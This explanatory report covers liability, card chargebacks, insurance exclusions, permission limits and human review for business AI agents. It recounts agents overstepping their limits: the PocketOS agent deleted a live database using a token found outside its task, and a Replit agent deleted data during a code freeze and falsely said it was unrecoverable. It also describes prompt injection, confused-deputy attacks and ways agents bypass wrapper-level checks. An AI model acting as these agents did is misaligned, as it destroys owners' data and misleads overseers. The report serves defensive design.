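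In the last row, the customer has a good reason to sue the builder directly for negligence. The cap doesn't protect the builder, because the customer never agreed to it. But the builder's contract may require the shop to indemnify it against claims arising from the shop's use of the agent, as Anthropic requires of individual users. The builder could then demand reimbursement from the shop, which has no money left. The Future of Life Institute's template bill would void contract terms that pass a developer's liability to other businesses, but only for the largest models.

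### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Card networks shift losses through chargebacks. A customer disputes a payment with the bank that issued the card. If the bank accepts the complaint, it credits the customer and takes the money back from the shop through the shop's bank. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence that the sale was proper.

American law also limits how much customers can lose to payments they did not authorise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual limits as $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, provided the customer gives the bank adequate notice. These rules help customers when a thief uses their card, but may not help when their own agent misunderstands an instruction.

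FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes a consumer who asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who started it had no actual authority. The consumer gave the agent access to the account and told it to buy a filter, so the law firm thinks the payment probably counts as authorised. Under Regulation Z, the credit card rule, the test is whether the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority, which leads to much the same difficulty. Chargeflow notes that regulators haven't yet applied either definition to AI agents.

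Visa's rules from October 2026 favour the shop and the bank. As Chargeflow describes them, the cardholder is responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as though the cardholder had made the payment. The provider must check the cardholder's identity and consent, put an expiry date on instructions, buy only within the limits the cardholder set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa doesn't explain who pays when an agent exceeds those limits, and has no separate procedure for disputes over agent purchases. A card network's rules can't take away customers' statutory rights.

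If a customer asks for a kettle under $60 and the agent buys one for $120, who pays may depend on how the customer words the complaint. If the customer says the payment was fraudulent, the bank that issued the card usually carries the risk, provided the agent paid through a network programme that verified it. Otherwise the shop does. If the customer accepts that the agent placed the order but complains about the kettle, the shop loses unless it can show that the order matched both its listing and the customer's instructions. Yet the shop sent what the agent ordered and may never have seen those instructions. The company that runs the agent made the mistake but owes nothing under the card rules. This gap is real, although Chargeflow, which describes it, sells dispute services to shops and has an interest in alarming them.

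The other networks have been less definite. Mastercard says it is working out with AI companies whether the merchant, the agent's developer or the customer should pay for an unwanted purchase. American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect cardholders from mistakes by registered agents if the agent had sent a signed record of what the customer wanted to buy. It hasn't explained whether merchants will bear any of that cost. The American Bazaar reports that Visa's Forestell expects to judge disputes as before, by asking whether the consumer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. Forestell said this might change when both did everything right.

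ChatGPT Wallet avoids most of this uncertainty for now. The user sees the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The approval also covers the seller and the delivery details, and the wallet has to ask again if one of them changes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that users keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes. But OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and a customer who stops approving each purchase faces the same uncertainty as the person with the wrong filter.

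European legislators may settle part of the problem. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would have consumers choose whether to confirm every contract their agent makes, only those that meet set limits such as a maximum price, or none. The proposal doesn't specify who pays for a chargeback. In Britain, the Treasury's consultation on payments by agents closed in October, and Chargeflow found no published response as of mid-November.

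All of these protections depend on paying by card or bank transfer. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons points out that such a payment settles instantly, with no chargeback or Regulation E protection. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but most do so only when a government or court asks. A consumer who lets an agent choose the payment method could lose these protections without noticing.

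### The generative AI exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. If a policy covered injuries to customers, it covered them whether a clerk or an AI agent gave the bad advice that caused them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that coverage lawyers call this unstated cover "silent AI", after "silent cyber", the cover for hacking losses that insurers unintentionally provided about twenty years ago.

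In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, offered insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to separate product liability cover. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide for insurance agents, defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition covers nearly every current AI agent, since even an agent that issues refunds works by generating text.

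The words "arising out of" could cause a lot of litigation. In the scald case, the insurer would argue that the injury arose out of the agent's advice, and the shop would argue that it arose out of a leaking kettle. American courts often read the phrase broadly, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), there was no leading case by July on how to interpret AI exclusions.

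General liability insurance would not pay for a wrongly refused refund, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. Businesses insure against mistakes that cause financial loss with errors and omissions (E&O) policies. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for E&O policies and for policies that protect directors. It applies even when a company fails to notice that material from someone else came from AI. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* finds that cyber insurance remains the steadiest source of cover, but mainly for hacking, data breaches and fraud. One agent error can lead to claims under several policies, and each may contain a different exclusion.

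Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain these exclusions. Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write them, couldn't say in July. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance and would profit from the exclusions, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and E&O policies. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quoted John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

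### Insurance for agent errors

Some insurers now sell the AI cover that others are removing. Testudo's policy, as Big "I" describes it, pays for financial loss that AI errors cause to other people, as well as for injury, property damage, defamation, copyright claims and accidental disclosure of protected data. It suits a shop that rents a customer service agent. Testudo won't yet insure developers or companies that customise a model for a particular application, so an agent builder would need another insurer, and a shop that writes its own agent might too. Munich Re and Armilla also offer cover for generative AI.

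These insurers ask for different guardrails. Testudo promises not to conduct long, intrusive audits. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Fenwick reports that some traditional insurers have raised premiums or now examine applicants more closely. A shop should answer insurers' questions carefully, because if it says that staff approve every refund over $50 and they don't, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim.

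Insurers could do a lot to improve guardrails, because they pay for failures and can compare results across thousands of businesses. But they first need to know which guardrails reduce claims. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports on an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply underwriters with that evidence. According to Hinton, standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. The figure depends on what counts as an AI incident, but it suggests that insurers can't simply reuse their questions about passwords and backups.

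### Whether insurers can price the risk

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $500,000 claim. It expects ten claims a year, costing $5 million in total, so it must charge each shop at least $5,000 plus a share of its expenses. If the shops' errors are unrelated, the insurer will pay between 5 and 16 claims in most years, and within a few years it will know whether the 1% estimate was about right.

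Now suppose all the shops use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a faulty update that affects all of them. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million in a bad one. If the bad year comes early, the insurer goes bankrupt. The insurer also learns very little from years without claims, because ten in a row would have a 90% chance if the true risk were 1% a year and a 60% chance if it were 5%.

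Real portfolios lie between these extremes. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run, which turns one faulty unit into thousands of identical claims. Past lawsuits are also a poor guide. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025, but most AI litigation so far has concerned issues like copyright, privacy and discrimination. Developers also replace models so often that last year's claims may come from software nobody still uses.

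Insurers can probably price scattered, moderate errors, especially if customers share their logs. They can also cover some of the risk that a model fails everywhere at once by limiting total payouts, as they do with other catastrophes. A shop can then buy cover for an ordinary mistake, but that cover may run out in a widespread failure. Cyber insurance gives some reason for optimism, because a large market in dedicated policies developed after insurers began excluding cyber losses from other policies.

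### Costs that small deployers can't prevent

Caps and exclusions together leave many losses with deployers, even when the agent builder or the developer could prevent them more cheaply. Suppose the builder in the $500,000 example has 5,000 customers like the kettle shop, and the same weakness causes ten of them a loss of that size each year. The losses total $5 million a year. The builder could fix the weakness for $2 million a year, but its caps limit what it owes to $60,000 per affected customer, or $600,000 in total. The fix would save $3 million a year overall, but it would cost the builder $1.4 million more than it saves the builder.

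If the shops paid for the fix themselves, it would add $400 to each shop's annual fee and spare the average shop $880 in losses that the builder doesn't cover. But a shop can't inspect the software to see whether the fix works, so it has little reason to choose a supplier that charges extra for it. Large customers can protect themselves in ways that a three-person shop can't. FBT Gibbons advises banks to demand audit rights and indemnities from AI suppliers, and Fenwick suggests that companies set up their own insurance subsidiaries to fill gaps in their cover.

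Suppliers can fairly reply that they don't control how a shop uses the agent. If the builder paid for every loss, the shop would have less reason to set refund limits or send reports of leaks to its staff, and careful shops would pay higher fees to cover careless ones. Builders also lose customers when their software fails publicly, and people who are physically injured can sue them regardless of the cap. Builders' incentive to prevent errors is weakest for financial losses, because the economic loss rule often blocks a direct claim against them and the contract limits an indirect one through the shop.

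Under a better contract, the builder would accept a much higher liability cap, or no cap, for faults that appear across its customers, and the shop would remain responsible for the permissions and limits it chose. The builder could insure its share and spread the premium over 5,000 customers, although it would face the same problem of claims arriving all at once. Both sides would need records that show which kind of fault caused a loss.

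## Limits on what an agent can reach and do

Even under a generous contract with the agent builder, the shop would still be responsible for the permissions it gives its agent, and those permissions largely determine how much damage a mistake can do. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a car rental software company, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder and its cloud provider both published detailed accounts. They agree on most of what happened but not on who should have prevented it.

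### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS used the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and rented its servers from the cloud company Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes how the agent handled a routine task on Friday 24 April. It was working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatched login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

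To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's API deleted the live database without asking for confirmation.

According to Crane, Railway stored customers' backups in the same volume as the data, so PocketOS appeared to have lost its backups too. The newest copy it could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

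Railway eventually recovered all the data, and both companies had confirmed this by 30 April (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). According to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site.

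A similar deletion had happened in July 2025 at Replit, whose coding agent builds apps that Replit also hosts. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked. This agent already had access to the live database, so it didn't have to find a stray token. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

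### What each company could have prevented

PocketOS left a powerful token where its agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. A nightly copy with another provider would have reduced the apparent loss from three months of bookings to one day's.

Crane says the company didn't know how powerful the token was and that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some that worked for only one project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limited where their holder could act, while Crane needed one that could only change domains. If the domains belonged to the live system, a token restricted to that system might still have been able to delete its database.

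Cursor, the agent builder, could have stopped the agent from opening files that contain credentials, or required approval before it sent a deletion request to an outside service. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems. Anthropic, the developer, could train its models to ask before they delete anything, which would make such accidents rarer for every customer but couldn't rule them out.

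Railway had the simplest remedy. It waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its website, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a database volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS deletion, extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The change protects every customer, whether the mistake comes from an agent, a script or an engineer. On Herbosch's test of who can prevent a harm most cheaply, Railway should answer for the instant deletion. PocketOS should still answer for the token and the missing backup.

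### Why a written instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

The safety rule that PocketOS's agent later quoted prohibited destructive git commands, which alter the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, but most engineers would have understood that the rule's purpose covered it. Written instructions depend on this kind of interpretation. The model processes them as text, along with the task and any error messages, and they make some outputs more likely without ruling out the others.

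An enforced limit, such as the £50 cap in the payment service, doesn't depend on how the agent interprets an instruction. Suppose 5,000 customers a year press for more than £50 and a written instruction fails with 1% of them. The shop then makes 50 excessive payments a year. With the cap it makes none, unless the cap has a bug or somebody changes it.

The limit must also be somewhere the agent can't bypass it. If the shop puts the £50 check in the wrapper but lets the agent run code and read the payment service's key, the agent can send its own request and avoid the check. PocketOS's agent bypassed the delay on Railway's website in much the same way. A limit is therefore safest in the service that holds the money or the data.

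Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how agents choose when nothing stops them from using excessive power. Each of 544 simulated tasks came with three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, any of which could do the job. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager, through the personnel system or by writing directly to the company database. Six of the 11 models chose a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. This became more common when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, but did so in 35 after two ordinary tools had returned temporary errors. PocketOS's agent had likewise run into an obstacle before it looked for a token.

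Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in October with eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They added an instruction to use the least powerful tool, labels showing how powerful each tool was, or both. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, show how much the instruction and labels helped.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
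|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels only | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction only | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The second column of results shows that the model often just tried the ordinary tools first, so the problem is further from solved than the first column suggests. Each of those tools would have worked on a second attempt, so the model never needed a powerful one. GPT-5.2 did much better and used a powerful tool in only 2.4% of tasks when it had both the labels and the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but it completed only 20% of tasks without extra help because it usually stopped and reported the errors. Stopping to report errors is often the right response when an agent is working on a company's live database.

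These models were no longer the newest by October, and the tasks were simulations, so current agents may behave better. But general safety training doesn't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues tested a small Qwen model trained to refuse harmful requests. It refused far more of them, yet its premature use of powerful tools rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed at using less power worked better, though one small model still had a rate of 27%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it.

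### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

Besides making ordinary mistakes, an agent can be manipulated. Its model receives everything as text, so it can't reliably tell information from instructions. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as though they came from the business using it.

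Filters catch some of these attacks, but an attacker can keep trying, so even a low success rate is dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email accounts and extensive control of their own virtual computers. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions, though they also resisted some attacks. The researchers had removed most restrictions and were looking for failures, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

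In security terms, an agent that uses its own permissions to do something for a person who lacks them is a "confused deputy". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes an invented purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent did the work. If the agent could only draft orders for approved suppliers, the attacker would gain very little. Such limits reduce the damage even when nobody has detected the hostile instruction.

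### Access, credentials and identity

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of research on the subject, explains that this involves more than choosing a list of tools. For the refund agent, the shop would have to decide:

- which tools the agent can see, such as refunds but not price changes;
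- whether the current step needs the tool, so that no refund can precede an order lookup;
- what details a request may contain, such as an amount no higher than the purchase price;
- how much data comes back, perhaps an order's status without the customer's full history;
- what any helper agent receives, which should be no more than its part of the job requires.

Someone has to write these rules and update them whenever the work changes. Rules that are too tight block legitimate refunds, slow the agent down and send customers to staff, and they can also lead the agent to improvise. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its whole email program, and the researchers found no proper check that the information was gone. It is harder to notice when rules are too loose, because the agent seems to work well until something goes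 wrong. Even good rules don't stop the agent from misusing access it needs, for example by refunding the wrong customer £40.

Credentials that expire when a task ends address the problem of forgotten tokens. The shop's system could issue a pass that allows one refund on one order within ten minutes. If the agent or an attacker found the pass a week later, it would be useless. However, the shop needs a reliable service to issue such passes, and a slow task may fail when its pass expires. Expiry also gives no protection while a pass is valid. A ten-minute pass with full control of Railway would still have allowed the deletion, which took nine seconds, so a pass must also allow only what the task requires. The issuing service has to work out what that is, and a manipulated agent may ask for too much.

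Railway now offers a connection for AI agents that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and the user selects which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still do damage with a tool it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

A company should also give each agent its own identity, with its own account and keys, rather than let it use an employee's. This doesn't block any action by itself, but it lets other systems apply stricter rules to agents than to people, and lets the company withdraw one agent's access without locking out everyone else. Railway's API treated the request from PocketOS's agent like any other because it carried a valid token. Separate identities mean more accounts to manage, and an agent that finds a person's token can still act as that person.

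American standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ideas for a possible NIST project. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in November.

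### Test systems, permitted actions and caps

An agent that works on a copy of the shop's database can make mistakes without affecting customers. The shop must pay for the copy and fill it with realistic data, preferably without real customers' details. PocketOS had a test system, but one token worked on both the test and live systems. The two systems therefore need different credentials, and an agent should not have the live credentials while it is testing. Confusion between the two systems still causes losses. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July.

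Separation doesn't help an agent whose job is to act on live accounts, such as one that pays refunds. The shop can instead write a list of permitted actions and block everything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden actions, which covers only the dangers somebody thought of. PocketOS's rule about git commands had that weakness. However, a list of permitted actions makes the agent less flexible, and someone must keep the list up to date. It also offers little protection if one entry is as broad as "run any command".

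Third parties can't rely on the agent's owner to write a good list. In August 2026 an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back, according to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The user wanted a place in a class but hadn't approved that method. The gym's system should have rejected both changes, which is another reason to enforce limits in the system that holds the data.

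Spending caps have to cover totals as well as single payments. If the agent can pay £50 at a time and makes 100 refunds an hour, it could lose £50,000 in a ten-hour night without exceeding the cap. A daily limit of £1,000 would cap that loss at £1,000. Limits on actions per hour also stop agents that get stuck in a loop and run up computing bills, as some did in Shapira and colleagues' study. But a daily spending limit can delay honest claims. If a faulty batch leads 60 customers to claim £40 each in one day, the agent can pay 25 of them, and the other 35 have to wait for staff. Rate limits also don't help against a single destructive request like the one at PocketOS.

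### Mistakes that someone can undo

Railway's 48-hour delay lets a customer reverse a loss that would otherwise be permanent. A shop can do something similar by holding replacement orders for an hour before dispatch, or by marking a customer record as deleted while keeping its contents. The extra storage is usually cheap. Keeping the data can conflict with a customer's legal right to have it erased, so the shop needs a separate process for erasure requests.

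A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A company that checks its systems on Monday may miss a 48-hour window that opened on Friday evening. Damage can also begin before the window closes. With Railway's new rule, PocketOS could have restored the database quickly, but the rental companies would still have been without their bookings until then. Some actions can't wait or can't be reversed. Once an email containing someone's address reaches a stranger, the shop can only apologise and ask the recipient to delete it.

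Backups are the last protection against deletion. The agent must have no credential that can change or erase them, which in practice usually means keeping them in a separate account, preferably with another provider. How much data the shop can lose depends on how often it makes a copy. Staff also need to practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete. Antipov reports that backups saved only part of the data in the July incident. Backups can't undo a leak. If an agent has been corrupting records unnoticed for two months, last night's copy is corrupted too, so the shop also needs some older copies.

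### Limits for the refund agent

The shop can choose among these measures by listing each action, the worst loss it could plausibly cause, and whether anyone could undo it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Action | Worst loss | Can the shop undo it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | A stranger learns a customer's address and purchases | No | The agent sees only the logged-in customer's orders and no card details |
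| Pay a refund | £4,000 at once, or many small overpayments | Rarely, once the money has arrived | £50 per order, never above the price paid, only to the original card, £1,000 a day in total |
| Refuse a refund | £40 each for hundreds of customers | Yes, if someone finds the error | An easy way to reach staff, and regular review of refusals |
| Order a replacement | A van full of kettles | Yes, before dispatch | One per order, held for an hour |
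| Email a customer | A serious injury after unsafe advice | No | Only the address on the order; messages about leaks, smoke or shocks go to staff |
| Change an order's status | Confused accounts | Yes, if the old value survives | Access to that field only, with earlier values kept |
| Delete customer records | £60,000 to rebuild three years of sales | Only from a backup | No access at all |

Deleting records is the easiest action to rule out, because the refund agent never needs to do it. Paying refunds is part of its job, so the shop has to accept some risk and cap it. The shop could base the daily limit on its own records. If it normally pays 12 refunds a day of about £40 each, or about £480 in total, a £1,000 limit leaves room for a busy day. If nobody checks the account over a three-day weekend, the shop can lose at most £3,000.

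Technical limits work less well on refusals and emails. An agent needs no special permission to refuse someone unfairly, and a spending cap doesn't prevent unsafe advice. Catching either problem depends on people reading some of what the agent writes. The most expensive loss in the table could come from an email, although permission to send email looks far less dangerous than permission to move money.

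### How widely organisations use these limits

Nobody seems to have published an official count of organisations that apply these limits to their agents. The closest figures concern ordinary software and user accounts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs for building and testing code), which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. It also cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. The vendor's figure may not be typical, but the workflow study is large, and workflows' needs are much easier to predict than an agent's. Companies that give agents existing accounts will probably give them the same excess access.

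Official advice is much stricter than that. The six agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The survey that Plumb reported found that many businesses already let agents change live systems unsupervised, or plan to. In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season of a television programme weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

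A company can find excess permissions by comparing those each agent holds with those it used in the past three months. It can then remove the unused ones and see what stops working. Agents will need some permissions only once a year, for stocktaking or tax returns, and staff can grant those for a day when needed.

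## Human approval and review of agent work

People can catch what technical limits miss at three points in the refund agent's work. A supervisor can approve an action, such as a refund above the agent's £50 cap, before it happens. Someone can watch the agent at work and interrupt it. Staff can review its past decisions, such as last week's refusals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these positions. A person is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and handling exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing overall results.

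Only approval can stop a mistake before it does harm, but the agent and the customer have to wait for it. Monitoring lets the work continue, but it depends on someone reacting in time, and PocketOS's database disappeared in nine seconds. Later review is easier to schedule and shows patterns, such as two customers getting different answers about the same fault, but it comes too late for someone who has already followed bad advice about a leaking kettle.

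People also influence an agent before it starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Besides monitoring agents and reviewing their code, the developers configured them in advance and worked out plans with them. Planning may be a good use of a person's attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of those users probably just preferred another approach, so the figures don't prove that people catch more errors in plans.

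### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a supervisor sees the message "Refund £65 on order 7731?" with two buttons. To add anything, the supervisor needs four things:

- information, including the customer's own message, the order and the returns policy;
- enough time to read it;
- the competence to recognise a mistake, such as knowing that a leak near the wiring is dangerous;
- the power to refuse, and to stop the agent if it keeps making the same mistake.

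If any of these is missing, the shop gets a signature but not much of a check.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file, and they approved 97% of these requests. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command was safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

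Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding the testers' refusals to the AI's would have stopped only six more.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own systems may do better. Anthropic also published the results to justify making automated approval the default, and its product is more useful when it runs unattended. The drop during long sessions fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

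Frequent approval requests can also lead people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic found in February that experienced users, who approve fewer actions individually, interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. It concluded that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. That is reasonable for code that developers can test and restore, but less reassuring for refused refunds, which produce no error message. Interruption rates also don't measure how many serious mistakes went uninterrupted.

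### Automation bias

Even a careful reviewer may accept a machine's output too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the software didn't flag it.

The effect can be large among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

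Training doesn't reliably prevent reviewers from deferring to faulty AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given recommendations with errors added in three of the six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those given unaltered recommendations.

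In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A shop should expect the same if its "approve" button takes one click and its "reject" button opens a long form.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, people rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, both at the US Military Academy at West Point and among the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all involved experts doing tasks like their own work, whereas many participants in the other nine had no stake in the answer. People who will have to deal with an angry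 customer may therefore be better reviewers than hired checkers, though the radiologists did badly at a task very close to their own work.

All these experiments tested advice, which a person could ignore. Someone reviewing an agent has to judge a series of actions, some already complete. That is probably harder, but the size of the effect in a mammogram experiment is not a reliable estimate of its size when people review an agent's refunds.

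### Checking finished work

Research on coding agents is more relevant to the shop's problem. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions, yet participants fixed the mistake in only 28 of the 71 cases with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

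Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they resolved the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much checking for longer would help. Beginners fixed 17% of the mistakes and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

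Participants fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the gain. The shop could likewise tell its reviewers which of their approvals later led to complaints.

More information about an agent's work doesn't necessarily help people review it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In one case, a participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items added to a food order, when the basket held only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an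 error they were more confident that the agent was right. The researchers warn of "an illusion of accountability". The studies were small, but the basket example suggests that the shop's reviewers should see the customer's message and the payment service's record, as well as the agent's account of them.

Many code changes proposed by AI agents get no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined such changes in popular software projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. Of the reviewed changes, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by humans, and the rest by both. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. When people do review AI-written code, they seem to put more effort into it than into human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on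 it.

### Reviewing 1,000 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 are faulty. A review takes two minutes, and a reviewer who looks at a faulty action catches the fault 80% of the time. The business can review everything, or it can rank the actions by risk and review the top tenth, which contains 14 of the faults. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Review everything | Review the riskiest tenth |
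|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 1,000 | 100 |
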